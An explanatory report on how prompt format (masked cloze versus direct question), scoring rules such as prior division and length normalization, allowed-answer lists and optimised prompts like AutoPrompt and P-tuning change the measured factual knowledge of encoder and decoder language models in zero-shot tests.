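# How masked cloze prompts and direct questions change what a language model appears to know in zero-shot tests

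## Two ways to ask a language model the same thing

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given some words, it computes how likely each possible word is to fill a particular place among them. Training on large collections of text leaves the model with a lot of information about grammar, word meanings and the world, and researchers have tried for years to measure how much. A common method is zero-shot testing, in which the tester gives the model a task it wasn't trained on, with no solved examples in the prompt, and counts the correct answers.

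A tester can ask a language model for a fact with a masked cloze prompt, which is a statement with a hidden word for the model to supply, such as "Dante was born in [MASK]", or with a direct question, such as "Where was Dante born?" Youssef, Koraş and colleagues (2023) give both examples in *Give Me the Facts!*, a survey of methods for testing factual knowledge in language models. A person who can answer one can answer the other, but they warn that estimates of a model's knowledge may vary significantly with the input.

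Researchers usually test encoder models such as BERT with blanks to fill, and decoder models such as GPT and Llama with questions. So when two published scores differ, the cause may be the models, the tests or both.

### What training prepares each model to do

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. An encoder model learns by restoring hidden tokens. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, picked 15% of the tokens in each training text at random and trained the model to predict the originals. They replaced 80% of the picked tokens with the marker [MASK], swapped 10% for random tokens and left 10% unchanged. To restore the token x_i, the model computes

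P(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}, x_{i+1}, …, x_n),

which means that it uses everything on both sides of the gap.

A decoder model learns to predict the next token from the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is then a product that runs from left to right:

P(x) = P(x_1) × P(x_2 | x_1) × … × P(x_n | x_1, …, x_{n−1}).

Devlin and colleagues made their smaller BERT the same size as OpenAI's first GPT, and the two architectures are nearly identical except for which tokens each position can draw on.

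This restriction largely explains why researchers usually give blanks to encoders and questions to decoders. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict*, use the example "This is a good movie". If "good" is hidden, an encoder can still use "movie", to the right of the gap, but a decoder has only "This is a", which almost anything could follow. A question avoids this problem because all the useful words come before the answer. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend blanks for masked models and prompts that end where the answer begins for left-to-right models.

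Pairing cloze prompts with encoders and direct questions with decoders is sensible, but the architecture doesn't require it. A decoder can complete a statement whose blank comes last, and an encoder can answer a question if the prompt ends in [MASK]. Clavié, Cooper and Warner (2025), in *It's All in The [MASK]*, put questions to ModernBERT-Large-Instruct, an encoder of about 400 million parameters, in this way. Their prompt contains instructions, a question, a lettered list of choices and the word "Answer:", followed by a single blank. *BERT Is Already a Denoiser* (2026) puts a row of blanks after "Answer:" so that a BERT-type model can write out the answer's words. *Multi-Target Few-Shot Prompting with Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes masked diffusion language models as generating text by filling blanks with context from both sides.

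Clavié and colleagues got their encoder to answer questions through instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks written as instructions with their answers. Developers mostly use this method on decoders. An encoder with one blank can give only a one-token answer, so the team trained on 20 million examples with one-token answers from FLAN, a large public collection of instruction tasks. Instruction tuning complicates the term "zero-shot" because the model has had a lot of practice at answering in that style, even though it has had no training on the test task.

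### One film review, asked twice

Take the review "No reason to watch it." The task is to classify it as positive or negative. Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020), in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, turn it into a masked cloze prompt by adding three words and a full stop:

> No reason to watch it. It was [MASK].

They then assign a label word to each class, such as "great" for positive and "terrible" for negative. Many papers call this assignment a verbalizer. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, about 30,000 of them in BERT's case, but only the probabilities of the two label words count toward the score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "terrible" gets 0.06 and "great" gets 0.02. The other 0.92 goes to words like "boring" or "awful" and is ignored. Between the two label words, "terrible" has 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.02), or 75%, so the scored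 answer is "negative", which is correct.

For the direct question, Mao, Middleton and Niranjan (2023), in *Do Prompt Positions Really Matter?*, supply a template for the same kind of review:

> No reason to watch it. Question: Is this sentence positive or negative? Answer:

A decoder now computes probabilities for the next token. Suppose "negative" gets 0.40 and "positive" gets 0.20. The scored answer is again "negative", with 67% of the two words' combined probability. The tester could also let the model write freely and search its reply for one of the two words. The reply "The reviewer disliked it" might then get no credit because it contains neither word.

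Both routes ended at the same answer here, but a good deal changed along the way besides the model:

| | Masked cloze prompt | Direct question |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | A statement that continues the review | A question about the review |
| Task explanation | None; the model has to infer the task from the sentence | The question states the task |
| Visible options | None; only the scorer has "great" and "terrible" | The prompt names both classes |
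| Answer space (the outputs the scorer allows or compares) | Two label words | Two class names, or any text |
| Scoring rule | Compare two probabilities at the blank | Compare two probabilities for the next token, or match a written reply |

The readout is the whole procedure that turns a model's probabilities or text into a scored answer. Each item in the table can change a score. Visible answer options are a long-standing concern in tests for people. *Mask and Cloze* (2022), a paper on generating language tests, reports that people given a list of choices tend to find the answer by elimination.

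In a zero-shot test, the label words have to convey the classes by themselves, because the model sees no examples. With examples, it can learn arbitrary label words. When Gao and colleagues trained their encoder on 32 labelled reviews, "cat" and "dog" worked almost as well as "great" and "terrible", at 91.5% against 92.7%. Choosing label words for a zero-shot test by trial and error on labelled data is not quite fair, because a real zero-shot user would have no such data. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) object in *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* that many supposedly zero-shot methods choose their prompts this way.

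### Three claims behind one score

People use a single accuracy figure to support at least three different claims:

- The model stores the information: training left something in its parameters that distinguishes Florence from Rome as Dante's birthplace.
- The model can produce the information on request, from an ordinary prompt.
- The model can follow this test's format, so that the scorer gets "Florence", or the letter next to it, in the place where the scorer looks.

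A correct answer is evidence for all three, unless it came from guessing or a hint in the prompt, but a wrong answer shows only that at least one of them failed, not which. This difference matters most when a tester concludes from a bad score that the model does not know the answer.

Clavié and colleagues tuned the same encoder in different ways and tested it on MMLU, a four-option exam that covers 57 subjects. Training only on answering questions gave a score of 37.07%. In another run, a labelling bug turned a fifth of the training examples into dummies, texts full of blanks whose "correct" filling was always the same meaningless token. That run scored 43.06%, and the advantage held when the team repeated the runs with other random seeds. Fixing the bug lowered the score slightly, to 41.83%.

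Dummy examples of this kind can hardly teach a model law or medicine. The extra six points more likely came from information the model already had, which the dummies either protected during tuning or made easier to use. Clavié and colleagues suspect that the dummies had a regularising effect, keeping the model from fitting its training data too closely. Whatever the mechanism, the 37% score did not reflect everything the model had stored.

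### Chance level and floor effects

A score means little unless it is compared with the chance level, the accuracy expected from random guessing, which is 50% with two equally likely options, 25% with four, and 10% with ten. The encoder that reached 43.06% on MMLU got 17.16% on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with ten options per question instead of four. Part of the drop occurs because a random guess is less likely to be right on MMLU-Pro. The model scored about 18 points above chance on MMLU and 7 points above chance on MMLU-Pro.

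Besides guessing at random, a program can score without knowledge by always choosing the most common answer. If 70% of the reviews in a test are positive, always answering "positive" scores 70%. This is the majority-class baseline, and on a lopsided test it is harder to beat than random guessing. Its score also depends on the measure. Gao and colleagues score two paraphrase tests with F1, which combines precision and recall for the "paraphrase" class. On one of them (MRPC), the majority-class baseline scores 81.2, well ahead of the zero-shot model's 61.9. On the other (QQP), the most common class is "not a paraphrase", so the baseline scores zero and the model's 49.7 looks much better by comparison.

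Gao and colleagues conclude that zero-shot prompting does much better than the majority class, and they take this as a sign of knowledge already encoded in the model, RoBERTa-large. That is fair for film reviews, where the model got 83.6% and the majority class gives 50.9%. Several other results are much less impressive. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the model got 51.3%, slightly below the 52.7% for the majority class. On telling subjective sentences from objective ones, it got 51.4%, compared with 50.0% for the majority class.

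After Gao and colleagues tuned RoBERTa on 16 subjective and 16 objective sentences, it classified sentences as one or the other with 91.2% accuracy. Thirty-two examples are very few for learning this distinction from scratch, so most of what the task needs was probably already in the model, and the zero-shot prompt failed to bring it out. Tuning also changed the model, so the 91.2% doesn't measure the original model's ability.

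Lu and colleagues tested a Chinese version of RoBERTa on shopping reviews without any tuning. It classified them with 73.12% accuracy when the prompt was about being "pleased", but with 50.49% accuracy when the label words were "yellow" and "green". Lu and colleagues infer from the second result that the model "has no classification ability". That was true with the second prompt, but the same model could classify the same reviews with the first.

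A score near chance therefore cannot show whether a model lacks the knowledge or the prompt fails to reach it. Such a score also has little room to fall, so it can hide the effect of an experiment. Statisticians call this a floor effect, and Ok and Lee (2026) encountered one in *Lost in the Prompt Order*. They gave models four-option reading tests and moved the passage from before the question and options to after them. Decoders lost 14.7 points on average, while encoders showed practically no change. Ok and Lee count the encoders' result as support for their explanation that a decoder processes the options before the passage and so cannot relate them to it.

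The explanation may well be right, but the encoders are weak evidence for it. They averaged between 21% and 24% in either order, which is close to chance, and a model that was not using the passage cannot lose the benefit of it. In an appendix, Ok and Lee set aside some small models of another architecture for the same reason, as too close to random to decide the question, and they remark that the encoders show the same pattern. Flan-T5 is much better evidence. It encodes the whole prompt in both directions, and its versions averaged from 53% to 77% with the passage first and lost only 2.3 points in the other order.

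Some of the encoder scores are lower than random guessing would plausibly produce. ALBERT-base, a small relative of BERT, scored 17.21% on the 3,498 questions of one test, and got the same score when the passage was moved. Random guessing on that many questions would almost always score within two points of 25%. A model that picks the same letter nearly every time would produce this pattern if that letter is seldom correct. The low scores would then reflect a failure to follow the format, and would be little evidence of whether the model could understand the passage.

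### Two meanings of "cloze"

Wilson Taylor devised the cloze test in the early 1950s for human readers, who had to restore words deleted from a passage. Devlin and colleagues cite Taylor as the inspiration for BERT's training task, and researchers working on encoders still use "cloze" in roughly that sense. Liu and colleagues use "cloze prompt" for text with a slot in the middle, as does *The Prompt Report* (2024), which links the style to models such as BERT.

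In work on decoders, "cloze" usually means scoring each answer choice as a continuation of the question, rather than filling in a masked word. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) shows two versions of a school science question that asks whether Earth's core is mostly basalt, iron, magma or quartz. In the multiple-choice version, the prompt lists the choices with letters, and the scorer compares the letters' probabilities. In the "cloze" version, the prompt has only the question and "Answer:", and the scorer tries each choice as the text that comes next. Gu and colleagues trace this method to the evaluation of GPT-3, which did much better with it than with letters. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) still use "cloze-style" in this sense in *Models Know Models Best*.

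A "cloze" test of a decoder may contain no blank and may well be a plain question. Conversely, Clavié and colleagues call their prompts cloze questions because each ends in a [MASK], but many of the prompts list lettered choices, the format that Lee and colleagues contrast with "cloze".

In this report, a masked cloze prompt is a statement with a [MASK] for an encoder to fill. Continuation scoring, which papers on decoders call "cloze", rates each full answer text by its probability as a continuation of the prompt. With lettered options, the prompt lists the answers as A, B, C and D, and the scorer reads the letter. A direct question can be used with continuation scoring, lettered options or a freely written reply.

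## How the scoring rule and the allowed answers decide the result

Several scoring rules are in common use, and they can give different answers for the same model and the same prompt.

### One blank, several answers

In the masked cloze prompt "I kept checking my watch. It was [MASK].", the first sentence is a film review whose correct class is negative. In this invented example, the most likely word for the blank is "long", at 0.060, while "good" gets 0.020 and "awful" gets 0.012.

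The simplest rule takes the most likely word in the whole vocabulary:

answer = argmax P(w | x), over all w in V.

Here x is the prompt, V is the vocabulary, and P(w | x) is the probability of the word w at the blank. "Argmax" means the candidate with the largest value. The answer, "long", fairly describes this film, but a scorer that accepts only "awful" will mark it wrong.

Testers who want a class usually allow only a set L of label words:

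answer = argmax P(w | x), over all w in L.

If L contains "good" and "awful", the answer is "good", and the scorer records a positive review. One possible reason is that "good" is a very common word after "It was", whatever came before. The tester can check this by giving the model "It was [MASK]." without the review. Suppose that "good" then gets 0.040 and "awful" gets 0.006. These are the prior probabilities of the two words, and dividing by them gives a third rule:

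answer = argmax P(w | x) / P(w | x₀), over all w in L,

where x₀ is the prompt without the review. The review halved the probability of "good" and doubled that of "awful", so the answer is now "awful", which is correct. The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of the word and the review.

A tester can also accept synonyms and add up the probabilities within each class. This can reverse the result again, and then once more, depending on which synonyms are on the list:

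| Rule | Comparison | Scored answer |
|---|---|---|
| Top word in the whole vocabulary | "long" 0.060 | "long" (wrong) |
| Better of two label words | "good" 0.020, "awful" 0.012 | Positive (wrong) |
| Division by the prior | "good" 0.5, "awful" 2.0 | Negative (right) |
| Sum, with "terrible" (0.010) added | Positive 0.020, negative 0.022 | Negative (right) |
| Sum, with "great" (0.005) added as well | Positive 0.025, negative 0.022 | Positive (wrong) |

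The way a test scores trivial variants of a word can change which answer wins. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) adds up the probabilities of each answer with and without a leading space, because these are different tokens. Under this rule, an answer with two variants at 0.25 each beats an answer with a single variant at 0.40, but a model that outputs its most likely token would give the second answer.

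*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA, a set of masked cloze prompts about facts, scored by the model's top word from a vocabulary of about 21,000 tokens. The paper includes some of BERT-large's answers, with probabilities printed as log-probabilities and converted to percentages here. For "English bulldog is a subclass of [MASK]", the model gave "dogs" about 74% and "dog" about 9%. The answer key has "dog", so this counts as a failure. For the position held by Pope Clement VII, it gave "cardinal" about 9%, "Pope" about 8% and "pope" about 7%. This was wrong by LAMA's rule, but it would have been right if the scorer had ignored capital letters and added the probabilities for "Pope" and "pope".

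### Answers of more than one token

Many answers take several tokens. With a decoder, the tester can multiply the probabilities of the tokens from left to right, or add their logarithms, which gives the same ranking:

log P(a | x) = log P(a₁ | x) + log P(a₂ | x, a₁) + … + log P(a_m | x, a₁, …, a_{m−1}),

where a is an answer made of the tokens a₁ to a_m. This is the summed log-probability, the basic form of continuation scoring. Since the logarithm of a probability is never above zero, each extra token lowers the sum or leaves it unchanged, and long answers are at a disadvantage. Length normalization compensates by dividing the sum by m, or by the number of characters in the answer.

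Length normalization can also overcompensate. Suppose the prompt is "The traveller lost the", "gift" is a single token with a probability of 0.10, and "souvenir" is split into "so", "uven" and "ir", with invented probabilities of 0.02, 0.9 and 0.99. "Gift" wins on summed log-probability, at −2.30 against −4.03, but "souvenir" wins on the average per token, at −1.34 against −2.30. The last two pieces of "souvenir" are nearly certain once the first is in place, so they raise its average without showing that the word fits the sentence. *BEAR* (2024), which presents a test of factual knowledge for encoders and decoders, uses the same two words to explain why averaging did worse than summing in its experiments.

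An encoder doesn't work from left to right, so it has no such product to compute. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, instead mask each token of a sentence in turn and add up the results:

PLL(S) = log P(s₁ | S∖1) + log P(s₂ | S∖2) + … + log P(s_n | S∖n).

S is a sentence of n tokens, s₁ to s_n, and S∖t is the same sentence with token t masked. To compare answers, the tester inserts each one into the sentence and chooses the answer that gives the highest pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL).

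The score is called a "pseudo"-log-likelihood because its terms don't add up to the log probability of the sentence. In a language with only two equally common sentences, "Hong Kong" and "Costa Rica", each sentence has a probability of 0.5. But if either word is masked, the other word determines it, so every term is log 1, or zero, and both sentences get a total score of zero, which corresponds to a probability of 1.

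The same thing happens inside words. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, show that PLL greatly overrates words that the tokenizer splits, with "souvenir" as their main example. It is easy to guess "so" when "uven" and "ir" are visible. If each piece of "souvenir" gets 0.99 in this way, the word as a whole gets 0.97 and beats "gift" at 0.10. Kauf and Ivanova's correction masks the token in question together with all later tokens of the same word:

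PLL_l2r(S) = the sum, over every token t of every word w, of log P(s_{w,t} | S without tokens t, t+1, … of w).

On BLiMP, a test in which the model should prefer the grammatical sentence of a pair, the correction raised RoBERTa-base's score from 85.4% to 86.7% and BERT-base's from 84.2% to 84.7%. These gains are small, but some published differences between models are no larger.

*Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) masks additional tokens after the target for a similar reason. It tries one mask and six masks, and keeps the better score for each task. This selection can only raise the scores, so it may account for some of the final figure.

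PLL also scores the words around the answer. Masking only the answer's tokens would take less compute, but *BEAR* reports that this does significantly worse. This is probably because the rest of the sentence also provides evidence. If "Florence" is the right answer, it should make "Dante" easier to predict.

### What a single [MASK] leaves out

One [MASK] holds one token, so a test with a single blank can't have "New York" as an answer. Petroni and colleagues accepted this limit for LAMA because longer answers would introduce choices such as length normalization, which "obscure the knowledge we are trying to measure". Their concern was reasonable, since "gift" and "souvenir" easily swap ranks.

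The limit strongly affects which facts are in the test. Petroni and colleagues dropped two of the five relations in one of their sources because most of the answers were too long. They used only 305 questions from SQuAD, a large question-answering dataset. The limit can also exclude a fact in one language but allow it in another. For example, "Hamburg" is one token for multilingual BERT, while the French "Hambourg" is two (Kassner, Dufter and Schütze, 2021, *Multilingual LAMA*).

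LAMA keeps only facts with single-token answers, and these are unlikely to be typical. Tokenizers tend to keep frequent words whole, so single-token answers tend to be common ones, and Petroni and colleagues found that BERT-large did better when its training text mentioned the answer more often. LAMA's scores are therefore probably higher than BERT would get on facts in general, even though the scoring treats "dog" and "dogs" as different answers. Common answers are also easier to guess. In the largest part of LAMA, always naming the most frequent answer for each relation would score 22.0%, compared with 32.3% for BERT-large.

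One way around the limit is to use several blanks, as *X-FACTR* (2020) also does. Kassner and colleagues give the model as many blanks as the answer has tokens and average over them:

score(e) = [log P(m₁ = e₁ | t_l) + … + log P(m_l = e_l | t_l)] / l,

where e is an answer with l tokens, t_l is the prompt with l blanks, and m_i is the i-th blank. All the blanks are empty at once, so the model predicts each token without seeing the others, and it can easily combine pieces of different names.

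When any combination of tokens could be the answer, multilingual BERT's top answer was right for 3% of the multi-token facts, on average over 53 languages. The figure rose to 17% when Kassner and colleagues limited the choices to answers that occur for the same relation, such as all the birthplaces in the test.

Some of that increase comes from removing an unfairness. For "[X] was born in [MASK]", multilingual BERT tended to name a year, which also completes the sentence. French grammar causes a different problem, because the word for "in" changes with the country ("à Chypre", "au Mexique", "en Inde") and a fixed prompt fits only some of the answers. But the list of allowed answers also removes every wrong guess that isn't on it, whether or not the model knows the person's birthplace.

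### When synonyms compete

In continuation scoring, the model spreads its probability over everything that could come next. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) argue in *Surface Form Competition* that this makes models look worse than they are, because different wordings of the same idea compete for probability. Their example is a question about what someone should use to submerge himself in water. The only sensible option is "whirlpool bath", but a model would be more likely to write "bathtub", an equally good answer that isn't among the options. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the probability given to "bathtub" leaves less for "whirlpool bath", and a wrong option like "puddle" may score higher.

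Holtzman and colleagues' remedy is division by the prior. They found that a model's estimate of how likely an answer is with no context at all varies wildly, so they measure the prior after a short phrase that suits the task:

score(a) = P(a | x) / P(a | x_domain).

In one example, x is "The bar closed because" and x_domain is "because". GPT-3 gave "it was crowded" a higher probability than "it was 3 AM". Dividing each answer's probability by its probability given only x_domain reversed the ranking.

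Across GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of eight sizes, this rule was best or tied for best on more than 60% of the test sets at every size. The accuracies of the largest GPT-3 (in %) show how much depends on the rule:

| Test | Summed log-probability | Length-normalized | Divided by the prior | Prior alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 | 10.6 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 | 16.3 |
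| ARC-Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 | 36.2 |
| HellaSwag (endings for a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 | 43.5 |

On OpenBookQA, which has four options per question, the same model scores either not far above chance or more than twice chance, depending on the scoring rule. No rule is best on every dataset. HellaSwag's wrong endings were written by a machine, and Holtzman and colleagues found that many of them are odd even without the passage. Scoring endings by the prior alone, which ignores the passage, gets 43.5% when chance is 25%. Dividing by the prior removes this evidence. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the tester wants to measure understanding of the passage or the ability to recognize natural English.

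Contextual calibration, a related method by Zhao and colleagues, multiplies each label's probability by a weight and adds a constant, choosing both so that all labels come out equal when the prompt contains no information. In the film example, weights of 1/0.040 and 1/0.006 and a constant of zero would make the labels equal, giving the same result as dividing by the prior. On film reviews, the largest GPT-3 reached 75.8% with calibration, 71.4% with dividing by the prior and 63.6% with neither.

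Dividing by the prior can improve accuracy even when synonyms aren't the problem. In the film example, it corrected the answer only because "good" is common. Holtzman and colleagues tried to isolate the competition between wordings with COPA, a test in which the model picks the more plausible cause or effect. They swapped the two halves of each item, so that the model scored the same sentence ("the bar closed") after different openings. With only one wording to score, different wordings can't compete.

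In the swapped test, the scored sentence is the same for every option, so its length and prior are constant, and dividing by a constant can't change which option wins. Summed log-probability, length normalization and division by the prior therefore had to reach the same accuracy, as they did. Holtzman and colleagues take this agreement as support for their explanation. Stronger evidence would be an improvement in the accuracy of summed log-probability once the competition was gone, but it improved for four of the eight models, stayed the same for one and got worse for three, including the largest.

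### More probability on the options, but not more right answers

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, put a number on the competition. For each option ℓ in the list L, let G_ℓ be the set of all wordings that mean the same, including ℓ itself. The competition is then the probability that goes to the unlisted wordings:

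SFC = the sum, over all ℓ in L, of P(G_ℓ | x) − P(ℓ | x).

Nobody can list every synonym, so this can't be computed directly. But the synonyms can't have more probability than the options leave over. If PMA is the total probability of the listed options, SFC is at most 1 − PMA. It follows that synonyms can't have changed the answer if

1 − PMA < P(best option | x) − P(second-best option | x).

For instance, if "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 is left. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", their combined total would be 0.45, still less than 0.55. In the film example, the two labels have a combined probability of only 0.032 and differ by 0.008, so counting synonyms could easily change which one wins.

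The easiest way to raise PMA is to show the model the options. On MMLU, a 57-subject exam, listing the options without the question raised PMA from almost zero to 67% on average. Adding the question raised PMA by only 3 more points, but it raised accuracy by about 12. The models mostly learned from the options which strings count as answers, and they needed the question to choose the right one.

Raising PMA did not always raise accuracy, as would be expected if competition were the main thing holding scores down. Wiegreffe and colleagues varied the prompt format and the number of solved examples for six models. On MMLU, the rank correlation between PMA and accuracy was 1.00 for Flan-T5, which was instruction-tuned, but −0.84 for OPT 30B and a small GPT-3 model, which were not. These two models did best when the prompt didn't show the options and PMA was lowest.

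This weakens the claim that competition explains low scores, but it doesn't show that competition is harmless. Listing the options in the prompt removes the competition but also introduces an exam format, which may be unfamiliar to a model trained only on next-token prediction. The harm from the format could outweigh the benefit. Dividing by the prior always helped when the prompt didn't list the options, but it usually hurt the strongest models when it did. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommend dividing by the prior for models without instruction tuning when the options aren't listed, and advise against it for instruction-tuned models.

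Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, tested the effect of wording more directly. They trained one set of decoders on English documents and another on a Spanish translation of the same documents, so both had the same information to learn from. On ARC-Easy, the 1-billion-parameter English model was 5.3 points ahead of the Spanish one on summed log-probability. Normalizing by tokens widened the gap to 8.0 points, while dividing by the prior instead narrowed it to 4.4. When the models wrote out their answers, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%.

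The team then wrote paraphrases of the options and gave each option the score of its most probable wording. The prompts included five solved examples, so this test isn't strictly zero-shot. Paraphrasing only the correct answers raised the English model's accuracy on ARC-Easy by about 8 points. This gain doesn't necessarily show hidden knowledge, because an option with six chances to get a high score will be chosen more often whether or not the model knows the answer. Paraphrasing only the wrong options lowered accuracy by about 12 points.

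Under the fair comparison, which treats every option the same way, the gap between the two languages shrank from 2.3 points to 0.3, mostly because the English score fell from 72.3% to 70.5% while the Spanish score barely moved. Some of the English model's correct answers apparently depended on badly worded wrong options. Holtzman and colleagues were right that wording distorts scores, but the distortion doesn't always make a model look worse than it is.

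Choices like these can affect which model looks best. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) ranked six Norwegian models under two reasonable-looking setups and got largely opposite orders, with a rank correlation of −0.6. The setups differed in five ways, including length normalization and the use of lettered options, so the scoring rule is only one possible cause. They also found that dividing by the prior helped less in distinguishing larger models from random guessing.

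### How much help is a list of allowed answers?

When a model writes its answer freely, the scorer has to match the reply against a key, so wording again affects the score. El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, propose to fix this by restricting what the model can write. They built the YAGO-QA set of 19,137 questions from YAGO, a cleaned-up database of facts. They chose 50 relations, took up to 400 subjects for each, and turned each subject-relation pair into a question with a template such as "What awards has [S] won?" All the people and things involved have a Wikipedia page, so the models had probably seen them in training.

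In retrieval-constrained decoding, a program fetches everything that YAGO lists as an answer for the question's relation, such as every award that anyone has won. It arranges the official names in a tree, token by token. As the model writes, it can pick only a token that continues one of the names or a separator that lets it start another answer. The model's parameters stay the same.

The questions had two correct answers on average, so El Hamdani and colleagues used F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of all correct answers that the model gave. The prompts contained a few solved examples. Llama-3.1-70B scored 32.3% with ordinary decoding and 46.0% with restricted outputs. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B went from 20.8% to 33.0%, slightly above the larger model's ordinary score.

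Some of these gains clearly come from correcting unfair marking. Asked who first broadcast the series "Doom Patrol", a model answered "DC Universe and later HBO Max" in a full sentence and got no credit, although the answer key lists DC Universe. Other gains are less clear, as when the model was asked what the Washington Square Arch is made of. It wrote "marble", while the key lists "Tuckahoe marble". When restricted to the list of allowed answers, it gave the full name. The model may have already known the full name, or the list may have supplied "Tuckahoe".

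An experiment by El Hamdani and colleagues helps separate the two effects. They replaced the list for each relation with a single list of 3.6 million names for all questions. The new list still enforces the official spelling and prevents extra text, but it is so long that it reveals very little about the answer.

| Model | Ordinary decoding | One list for all questions | A list for each relation |
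|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8 | 29.1 | 33.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 32.3 | 35.8 | 46.0 |

For the 70B model, the long list accounts for 3.5 of the 13.7 points gained. The other 10.2 points, about three quarters of the gain, appeared only with a short list specific to the relation. For the 8B model, about two thirds of the gain came with the long list. El Hamdani and colleagues present the whole gain as knowledge that ordinary tests miss, which seems too generous for the larger model. The short lists come from the same database as the answer key, so they always include the correct answer and leave out most wrong ones. Even the long list helps somewhat, because once the model has started a name correctly, the list may allow only one way to finish it.

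Still, a short list helps little if the model hasn't stored the relevant facts. SmolLM2-135M, a very small model, had the same short lists and scored 2.5%, below the 5.1% from always naming the most common answer to each kind of question. Llama-3.1-70B must have stored a good deal of information to reach 46.0%. But choosing from a short list is closer to recognising an answer than to recalling one, and a user who asks the model a question doesn't supply a list.

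## Experiments that reword the blank

Changing the words around the blank can change a model's score even when the model, the facts and the scoring rule stay the same. Researchers have raised scores this way many times with BERT and related models, mostly on the facts in LAMA. The gains were large, and it took several more experiments to explain them.

### One template per relation

Petroni and colleagues took LAMA's facts from four sources. The largest, T-REx, has 34,039 facts from the public database Wikidata, covering 41 relations such as place of birth, native language and employer. Google-RE adds 5,527 facts about births and deaths, and ConceptNet adds 11,458 pieces of everyday knowledge, such as "Birds have [MASK]". The rest are SQuAD questions that the team rewrote as statements. For T-REx and Google-RE, the team wrote one template per relation, such as "[X] was born in [MASK]", and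 replaced [X] with each subject.

Papers call LAMA's top-word rule precision at one. By this measure, BERT-base (the smaller BERT, with 110 million parameters) scored 31.1% on T-REx, 15.6% on ConceptNet, 14.1% on SQuAD and 9.8% on Google-RE. Nearly all the later work uses T-REx.

Petroni and colleagues knew that other templates would sometimes do better, so they argued that their score was a lower bound on what the model knows. They compared prompting the model to querying an ordinary database, which has one name for each relation. If a relation is stored as "works-For" and a user asks for "is-working-for", the user gets nothing, although the information is there. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) repeats the argument, on the grounds that there is usually more than one way to express a relation. The argument assumes that a prompt can hide knowledge but can't make a model look better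 informed than it is.

### Better prompts for an unchanged model

If the score is only a minimum, better prompts should raise it. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2020) looked for better prompts in two ways. They collected Wikipedia sentences that mention both the subject and the answer of a known fact, and kept the words that connect the two. For example, "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" gives the template "[X] was born in [Y]". They also paraphrased prompts by translating them into German and back. For each relation, they tested the candidates on a separate set of facts and chose the one that produced the most correct answers.

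The team released these prompts as LPAQA. With the best single prompt for each relation, BERT-base reached 34.1%, and a weighted combination of many prompts reached 39.6%. Some tiny changes had large effects, such as replacing "plays in" with "plays at", which gained 23.2 points for the relation between athletes and their positions.

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AUTOPROMPT*, gave up on readable English. Their prompts consist of the subject, a few "trigger" tokens and the blank. The triggers start out as [MASK] markers, and a program replaces them one at a time. To choose a replacement, it uses the fact that BERT represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The program computes the gradient, which is the direction in which the trigger's embedding would have to move to make the correct answers more likely. It then estimates the benefit of each word w in the vocabulary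 as

benefit(w) ≈ e(w) · ∇ log P(correct answer | prompt),

where e(w) is the embedding of w and ∇ is the gradient at the trigger's position. The program tries out the most promising words and keeps the best. After many rounds on up to 1,000 facts per relation, the result for "plays in [MASK] position" was "[X] ediatric striker ice baseman defensive [MASK]". Prompts with seven triggers brought BERT-base to 43.3%.

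*GPT Understands, Too* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) presents P-tuning, which replaces the prompt's wording with embeddings that don't belong to any word. This is possible because BERT turns every token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. P-tuning puts three of these wordless embeddings before the subject, three between the subject and the blank, and three after the blank. Training adjusts all nine with the help of a small extra network, while BERT's own parameters stay fixed. OptiPrompt, from Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, is a simpler version that can start from the embeddings of a handwritten prompt and adjust them.

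| Prompts | How the team found them | BERT-base on T-REx (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA | Wrote them by hand | 31.1 |
| LPAQA, one per relation | Mined and paraphrased text, then chose by accuracy | 34.1 |
| AutoPrompt | Swapped tokens, guided by the gradient | 43.3 |
| P-tuning | Trained embeddings | 48.3 |
| OptiPrompt | Trained embeddings, starting from the handwritten prompt | 48.6 |

All five figures are for the full 34,039 facts. The P-tuning paper also has results for about 29,000 facts whose answers are single tokens for both BERT and GPT. On these, BERT-base scored 31.7% with handwritten prompts, 45.2% with AutoPrompt and 52.3% with P-tuning. Figures from the two sets of facts aren't comparable.

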